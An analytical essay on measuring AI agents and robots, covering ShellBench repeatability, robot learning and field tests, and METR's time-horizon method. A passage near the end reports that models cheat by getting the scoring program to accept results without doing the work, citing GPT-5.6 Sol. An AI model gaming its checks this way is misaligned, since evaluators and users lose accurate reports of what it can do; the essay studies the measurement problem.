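An agent that completes a short task once may still fail it the next time. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested this on 100 everyday tasks based on more than ten million requests to AI assistants. Each task comes with a realistic collection of files, typically nearly 200, some of them out of date. The median run took one to three minutes, depending on the harness, so the results measure repeatability rather than endurance.

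GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts at a task under the same conditions, it passed at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time. These figures are averages over five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort.

If each of the three attempts had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the agent would pass at least once 95% of the time (1 − 0.375^3), but all three times only 24% of the time (0.625^3).

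| Result of three attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Some pass and some fail | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| All fail | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra is fairly dependable on about half of all the tasks and fails repeatedly on about a quarter. Somebody who gives an agent the same kinds of work every day can learn which ones to trust it with. But a long plan is harder to complete if it includes a task the agent repeatedly fails, since trying again will rarely help.

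Many of the failures are less serious than they sound. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that suited every guest and name the files that determined the budget and timing. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed because they didn't name the files. Their restaurant choice was still usable, though the agent had failed to follow an explicit instruction in a job lasting a couple of minutes.

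Other failures would matter more. On a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On another task, 79% of attempts left out a plan for collecting a child from school. Koc and colleagues class this as a safety failure, even if the answer never mentions the child. Someone planning around other people's needs has to remember many such things at once.

An AI judge graded 90 of the 100 tasks, which adds some uncertainty. It agreed with people on 90% of a sample of individual requirements. When it graded 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Random inconsistency like this would make the three attempts look less alike, so it can't explain the clustering. If the judge misread the same task every time, that could explain part of it.

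The harness made little difference on ShellBench, where average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, although it had made a very large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The ShellBench runs may be too short for memory to matter much. If so, short tests will miss some of the weaknesses and improvements that matter most over several days.

### How agents compare with a skilled person over a week

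By November 2026, METR's tests seemed to show that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The one-week figure is presumably for METR's usual success rate of 50%.

Naam argues that records from inside AI companies show much less. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete four-hour tasks 93% of the time if the hazard rate is constant, or 84% if *k* is 0.6. OpenAI's October figure for real tasks of two to four hours was 46%. The measures differ because OpenAI counted any human help against the agent, but the gap is still too large to read METR's result as a week of ordinary work.

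Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes what the tests leave out. Real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, goals can change during the work, and people may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well. A week of work may also need several different skills. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, so an agent that writes excellent code could still get stuck on an awkward booking website.

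A skilled person is probably still more dependable when a week of work has these features. An experienced event organiser knows that a venue's silence since Monday is a bad sign, and will phone before anybody reports a problem. They also remember why the client rejected the cheaper option, and ask when two instructions conflict. Agents can do each of these things some of the time, but a week's work may require all of them. Ngo's prediction about multi-day plans therefore looks right for the end of 2025, and it probably still held a year later for work without good tests. For software with thorough tests and an engineer in charge, agents can already do in days what would take a small team months.

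Few studies have measured how well people do week-long work, so the human side of this comparison relies mostly on ordinary experience. ShellBench compares models only with each other. *Vending-Bench* had a single human player, who did worse than the best model's average. METR's baselines include many people, but they were often new to the software they worked on, and they also failed many of the longer tasks.

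Better human baselines would be expensive. Paying three professionals $150 an hour to each do 100 forty-hour tasks would cost $1.8 million in wages alone. Three attempts per task would also be too few to show whether a good professional fails one week in ten or one in fifty, a difference that would matter to an employer choosing between a person and an agent.

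## Manual work and robots

Nearly every adult can fold a towel or make a bed. Robots still can't do most manual jobs as well as an ordinary competent worker, let alone the best one.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

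The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving to see and move better for many millions of years, while people have done mathematics for only a few thousand. Movement therefore feels effortless, and people can't explain how they do it. Hardly anyone could write down rules for catching a glass as it slips, which was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write every rule a robot followed.

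This explanation fits the robots of 1988 better than those of 2026. Sight is far older than language, yet neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation. Balance is also ancient, yet robots can now do backflips. Neural networks also learn from examples, so nobody has to spell out the rules behind a skill.

The amount of practice and feedback available seems to matter more than how long ago a skill evolved. The Robot Report describes human muscles as imprecise and credits the body's many sensors for the precision of human hands. It adds that people are born with these muscles and sensors but have to learn dexterity. A child who handles things for ten hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of practice by age six. A robot needs some substitute for both the sensors and the practice.

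### From camera images to movements

Most of the leading attempts use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Google introduced the approach with RT-2 in July 2023, two months after Ngo's forecast. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near some framed photographs and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* reports that the robot did so, although she had never appeared in the robot training data. The model had learned from the internet what she looks like and connected this to the right movement.

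Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a much newer model from Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and the positions of the robot's joints. It can also receive images from the last few seconds as a short memory.
2. A planning model turns a broad instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into the next small job, such as "open the fridge door".
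3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. This shows details that are hard to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.
4. The main model produces a sequence of 50 target positions for the arms and grippers, which covers one second on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, and the model then produces a new sequence from fresh images.

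The robot gets a new sequence two to three times a second. If a cup slips, the next sequence starts from the cup's new position.

Step 4 is hard because there is often more than one good movement. A robot can reach around a cup on the left or the right, but the average of the two movements would hit the cup. To avoid this, the model starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into one plausible sequence.

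### Where the training data comes from

The most direct way to teach a robot is to steer it by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. This is slow, so developers add other data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web.

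Physical Intelligence's newer model also learns from failures. People label the recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, so that the model learns to associate each label with a way of moving. When the robot is used, its instructions always specify a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

Robots can also learn from practice. The company had used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for jobs such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It then included recordings of that practice in the training data for π0.7. Ai and colleagues found that this one general model roughly matched the specialists, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. The results got worse when the researchers left the robots' own attempts out of the training data.

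Those comparisons are with the company's other models, not with people. In one exception, the model folded a T-shirt with a type of arm it had never used for laundry, and did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that arm. But the operators controlled the arm remotely, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Tesla's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect the methods behind chatbots to produce very capable humanoid robots within a few years, according to The Robot Report. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg (2025) expects a longer wait because robots have far less training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data,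 which many people and robots had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting an equally large set for robots would take 100,000 years.

Nobody expects the rate to stay the same, and companies have already collected much more data. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model that Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world movement data. Dyna Robotics (2026) used more than a million hours of video filmed from people's point of view. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, gathers similar video through a phone app and wearable cameras. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the company claims its collection, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second.

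| Data | Equivalent in continuous years |
|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | 100,000 |
| Largest robot dataset known to Goldberg in 2025 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's movement data | 11 |
| Dyna Robotics' human video | 114 |
| New video in Figure's Index | 2,100 added per year |

At its reported rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years, or much sooner if the rate keeps rising. But a video doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to repeat the movement. Goldberg warns that software can only roughly reconstruct a hand's three-dimensional position from a flat picture, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

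Simulation works well for flying and walking, but it has a similar weakness with gripping, which depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of the surfaces. These are very hard to measure, so a robot that learns to hold a glass perfectly in simulation can still drop a real one.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. Its machines combine neural networks with older, hand-designed methods for planning movements, so they were reliable enough to sell before anyone had a huge dataset. But all of this data comes from handling packages, and a general-purpose robot also needs varied data.

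The target of 100,000 years may also be too high. Robots can use much of what models have already learned from text and pictures, as RT-2 did with Taylor Swift. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on housework data from 3 to 104 locations, and performance generally improved with more locations. In mock homes that were not in its training data, the 104-location version did about as well as a model trained on data from those homes. Robots do lack data, but the calculation is a poor way to predict when they will have enough.

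### Robots without a sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the data robots learn from leaves out touch, which is essential to dexterity, so more of the same data won't help. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

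Brooks also thinks people misunderstand why neural networks succeeded with speech and images. Engineers had spent decades learning to record, transmit and play back sound and pictures, so they knew which information to keep. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so filming millions of hands would leave out most of what the hands feel.

A reader of his essay replied that losing a sense is different from learning without it. A robot could learn to rely on other sensors from the start, such as cameras on its wrists. It also has some indirect information about force, because a gripper that stops closing has probably met something solid.

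Some evidence supports this reply. Ai and colleagues report that their model can peel vegetables, make espresso and turn a shirt inside out, and the inputs they list for it are images, instructions and joint positions, with no touch sensors. Dyna Robotics claims in a press release that more training on human video raised its success rate on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%.

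Vision alone is clearly enough for more jobs than Brooks's argument implies if read strictly. His argument is strongest for work that people do by feel, such as finding the right object in a bag without looking. He also notes that folding towels requires little force or touch and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. A robot's success at folding towels, a favourite task in demonstrations, is therefore weak evidence that it could light a match.

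### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Robots used to do well mainly in the rooms where they had trained. In 2025 Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested the robot-control model π0.5 in three real homes that were new to it. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer, and many of the jobs took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task and gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%. They reported consistent success, but ten trials are too few to distinguish a robot that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 90%.

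The 2026 model followed sequences of three to six instructions in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms much better than its predecessors did. It was also better at following instructions that contradicted its training, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the bin for dishes. This suggests that it was responding to the request and not just repeating what it usually did in a kitchen.

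Figure ran a larger and stricter test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. A humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes near San Francisco. It had trained on these three jobs elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules:

- The robot had to finish the whole task, with no partial credit.
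- It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.
- The corners of a folded towel had to meet within an inch.
- If a person stepped in for safety reasons, the attempt failed.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), compared with about 9% for the same system without Figure's human video. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) says the evaluation was blind, which makes it harder for scorers to favour one version. This is good evidence that video helps robots with rough household tasks, despite Goldberg's doubts. It doesn't answer Brooks, because an inch (about 2.5 centimetres) is within the margin he said robots could manage without touch.

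According to 爱范儿, Figure's previous model, which needed data from the place where it would work, succeeded about as often at a single site as the new model does in unfamiliar rooms. If so, unfamiliar rooms are no longer the main problem, because the robot fails too often even in familiar ones.

A robot that completes a whole job only 56% of the time can still be fairly good at each movement. Suppose the job is to pick up 14 toys. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the robot succeeds with each toy about 96% of the time, since 0.96^14 is about 0.56. To finish the job 99% of the time, it could miss only about one toy in 1,400, compared with one in 25 now.

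Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that these are company figures without independent peer review. Figure also released about four hours of video. In one scene the robot misses an object, changes its angle and tries again, which is encouraging, but a company can choose which scenes to show. The videos are more useful as evidence about speed. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the robot took more than five minutes on four towels, a job most people would finish in about one minute.

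Outsiders would have to repeat such tests to settle the matter. That is hard to do when a company offers its model only with its own robot, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* says Figure has planned to do. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence and another company, Generalist, opened waiting lists for customers who want to run the companies' models on other robots, which should make independent tests easier.

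### Robots at work

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of them repeat the same movements on identical parts, so they have little to do with Ngo's forecast about neural networks.

BMW tested an earlier model of Figure's humanoid robot at a factory in South Carolina in 2025. Over ten months, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 working hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. This was respectable, steady work, but the robot did one job at one station, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions around it.

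Ambi's sorting machines handle more varied objects. If the company's 22 years of data are all working time, the machines sorted 100 million packages at an average of about 520 an hour each, or one every seven seconds. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would be an error rate of about 0.6%, which is tolerable because a person can pick up the package and the drop affects very little else.

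There is less evidence from other businesses. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, reports that Weave uses Physical Intelligence's AI to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and Ultra uses it to pack orders in warehouses. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) also describes a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the loader, and includes a video of this at double speed. Such videos show that a robot has done the job at least once, but a customer needs to know how many hours it works between failures and how often a person takes over remotely.

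The share of human control determines whether a robot saves any labour. If each robot needs help *h* times an hour and each problem takes *m* minutes to fix, one person can look after at most

60 / (*h* × *m*)

robots. A machine that drops three packages an hour, each of which takes a minute to deal with, allows one person to look after 20 machines. If a household robot needs ten minutes of help every half hour, one person can look after only three.

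### From a demonstration to daily use

A laboratory robot arm was stacking blocks by 1961. The long delays between such demonstrations and useful products have several causes, and better AI removes only some of them.

Cost is one obstacle for robots. Computer chips became cheaper partly because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink as much because it needs strong motors and a solid frame. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks guesses that today's robots might be four times as large as necessary, so prices might fall by a factor of four. The robot maker 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. That monthly fee would pay a cleaner for nearly 17 hours at $30 an hour. The robot would have to replace about four hours of cleaning a week to be worth the fee, before counting any time its owner spends correcting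 it.

A robot's speed matters more in some jobs than in others. One that folds clothes at a third of human speed could still be useful if it worked all night, but it would hold up a production line. It would also have to be reliable enough to work unattended, because a slow robot that needs a supervisor saves no labor.

Walking robots pose a particular safety problem. They use powerful motors to correct their balance, and when they fall, their legs can swing hard into anything nearby. Doubling every dimension of a robot increases its mass eightfold, so a small humanoid that seems harmless is a poor guide to the danger of a full-sized one. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it walks. A robot can't help an elderly person out of bed from that distance. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in this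 argument but doesn't change the physics.

Rare failures may cause the longest delay. A household robot that handled 200 objects a day would make two mistakes a day at a 99% success rate and one every five days at 99.9%. Some of those mistakes would involve a full glass or a hot pan. For each tenfold improvement, developers must fix mistakes that are ten times rarer, which take ten times as much robot experience to find. Physical Intelligence says its customers improve their robots by collecting new demonstrations of whatever the robots got wrong.

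Self-driving cars went through the same process. Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 its taxis operated in several American cities. The cars could handle ordinary traffic long before that, but the company also had to deal with unusual events that a driver might meet once a year.

The delay ended only partly, because Waymo operated in selected cities and kept people on call to guide the cars remotely when something unfamiliar happened. Brooks observes that "self-driving" once meant a car that needed no further human input, but has come to mean one with nobody in the driver's seat. Household robots also seem to be starting out with remote human help, since NEO's owners can schedule an expert to guide the robot through tasks it can't do alone.

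The delay could be shorter or longer for robots than for self-driving cars. It could be shorter because mistakes in some jobs, such as folding towels, harm nobody, so companies can sell robots that still make them. It could be longer because driving is one job, in which a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a general household robot has to touch thousands of different things and do many jobs, each with its own rare failures.

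### What robots can do at human level

Ngo's prediction about manual labour was right at the end of 2025 and still looked right a year later. Robots match ordinary workers on some jobs, mostly where a company can control the surroundings or limit the variety of the work.

| Work | Robots compared with a competent worker |
|---|---|
| Welding or painting identical parts | At human level or better, usually with fixed movements |
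| Sorting packages | Probably close to human level, with a few drops an hour |
| Driving a taxi in selected cities | About human level, with remote help |
| Loading metal parts at one station | Steady in a long pilot, behind barriers |
| Folding clothes in a laundry | In commercial use, but with little public evidence on speed or errors |
| Tidying and making beds in an unfamiliar home | Well below human level |
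| Finding or assembling small objects by feel | Far below human level |
| Lifting or washing a frail person | Not yet safe for a full-sized walking robot |

A typical manual job also combines several kinds of task. A hotel cleaner makes beds, scrubs showers, notices a broken lamp and finds an earring under the sheets. A robot that could only make beds would change the cleaner's job but couldn't do all of it.

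## Measuring AI by how long a task takes people

News reports that AI can do a week's worth of human work are based on one measurement, METR's 50% time horizon. That measurement is the closest anyone has come to testing Ngo's idea of grading AI by human time, so it matters what METR means by an hour or a week.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, which has five steps:

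1. METR collects tasks. Its suite from January 2026 has 228, mostly software work such as writing a function or training a small neural network. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's figure instead.
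3. Each model attempts the tasks repeatedly, with the same instructions as the people and no help. METR ignores how long the model takes.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

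The curve is a logistic curve, with the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

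Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the task length doubles four times, so each doubling halves the odds. This makes β about 0.69 and, with time in minutes, α about 4.09.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
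| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, almost exactly METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so a computer finds the α and β that fit best. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

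A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't follow every change in the results. METR warns that a model can improve on tasks it rarely completes and get a lower 80% horizon as a result. Suppose the model in the table improves from 20% to 50% on four-hour tasks, stays the same at 15 minutes and one hour, and makes equal numbers of attempts at each length. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises from one hour to about two and a half hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to about eight minutes.

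There is no deep reason to use this particular curve. A comment on *how to game the metr plot* notes that many other curves fit about as well and lead to the same exponential trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical puzzles, describes the curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails. Ord's half-life model is an attempt to explain that.

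### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The faster pace has continued. Most of the estimates below are Lee's from April 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
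| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

METR changed its method during this period. The 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, when it also recalculated the horizons of 13 other models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR published the Mythos estimate after this correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it makes little difference to a rise from one hour to 16.

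On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. According to the article in The Information that Faisal relays, the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same article.

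Those two figures fit the rest of the series. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came out about 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each doubling took 3.4 months on average.

But a working week is a round number, and the estimate is probably very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval for Mythos as 8.5 to 55 hours. If the interval for GPT-6 Astra is proportionally as wide, it runs from about 21 to 138 hours, though the new long tasks probably narrowed it.

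*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in about April 2027 and a year in about May 2028. Past data can't confirm that the trend will continue. Jonas Moss showed in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

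### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. METR was running out of such tasks by early 2026. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 took people eight hours or more and only five took 16 hours or more.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that its horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours and 49 minutes, had an interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Because of this uncertainty, METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line.

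The longer tasks in the November update should help, but METR seems to have estimated how long at least some of them would take people. If so, the new horizons depend more on experts' guesses about human speed than the old ones did.

Models also cheat by getting the scoring program to accept a result without doing the work. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

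A model's estimated time horizon can vary widely depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, these rates put the 50% horizon at about 11, 21 or 37 hours. If the odds fell more slowly with task length, the estimates would be even further apart.

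Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants the work done. But it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

### Whether ten times as long means ten times as hard

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these are equally large improvements. They applied item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate both question difficulty and student ability from the same set of answers. They treated 26 AI models as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

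METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relationship and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the three-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones. Their curves predicted results held back from the fitting better than a METR-style curve did on all 12 measures they used.

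The flat stretch mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 spans most of that stretch, so the actual improvement was probably smaller than it looks on the chart. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their result matters more for the future. The tasks they studied take up to 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If 100-hour tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply after a modest improvement in models. If they are much harder, METR's line will flatten even if models keep improving as fast as before.

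Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. The model got the same result every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that a model can do about half of the tasks of that length and can't do the rest. GPT-6 Astra's successes and failures on everyday tasks were similarly consistent.

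The time a task takes people is a worse guide to AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which this time predicted AI success poorly on questions about videos, and another team's similar finding for a broad range of paid work. A time horizon is useful only where tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI.

### The people behind the hours

METR treats the human time for each task as an exact number, although it is often based on only a few people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

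The horizons were less stable than the doubling time. People differ a lot in speed, and an error as large as the typical difference between them would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time would not change, because such an error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

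METR's averages also include only the people who finished a task. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, but METR drops the attempt. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for one possible bias that could change the doubling time. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers. If those engineers were twice as fast as the people who did the easy tasks, METR's times for the long tasks are too short. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with old ones, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

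Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a broader objection. He argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers on contrived tasks, and that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. For the tasks, he relies largely on METR's own list of differences from real work:

- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for value judgements.
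- The work involves no other agents to cooperate or compete with.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake severely.

METR has found similar growth on other benchmarks, which might suggest that these differences don't matter much. Witkin replies in Transformer that many of the human times for those benchmarks are guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. Benchmarks with the same faults can produce similar results that don't hold for ordinary work.

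Witkin's objection to the sample of engineers is a good reason not to take the hours literally, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because slow or unusual engineers would distort old and new models' horizons by about the same factor. His objection to the tasks is harder to answer. If AI improves fastest on work that a program can score, a set of such tasks will overstate progress on other work, and recalculating the human times would not correct that.

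### Nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares METR's results with real work at two companies that use agents every day, using figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own research. He concluded that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

For comparison, Naam estimated the 80% horizons that METR's method would give for the newest models. He used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, every five extra points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

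The factor of 33 implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours. This is plausible, because Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 19% of its 50% horizon, and 19% of 40 hours is just under eight hours. So Naam hasn't exaggerated what METR's results would lead people to expect.

Much of the gap arises because the two estimates are based on different people's working time. METR's engineers usually start without knowing the software, whereas an OpenAI researcher often works on code they helped to write. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applies here, a task that takes METR's engineers eight hours would take a researcher roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. That is still two to six times as long as Naam's 16 minutes.

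He acknowledges the difference in familiarity, which he puts at up to tenfold, and argues that the gap is too large for it to explain everything. That seems right. But the two sides also measure different things:

- Researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may give agents the dull ones or the ones they are stuck on, and agents' success at OpenAI varies greatly with the kind of work.
- Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and tools break. METR tries to remove such problems from its tasks.
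- OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, while METR timed people on most of its own.

If 15% of requests can't succeed whatever their length, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. Under the formula in the worked example, that would cut its 80% horizon by about three quarters. Naam arrived at 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so OpenAI did not measure it.

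The gap can also be estimated at a 50% success rate, which is closer to the rates OpenAI published. The table is based on the unassisted success rates OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. Its estimates come from treating these ranges as single lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two rates.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
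|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week, so a difference in familiarity at the top of Kwa and colleagues' range could explain the whole gap. The 50% horizon also doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues.

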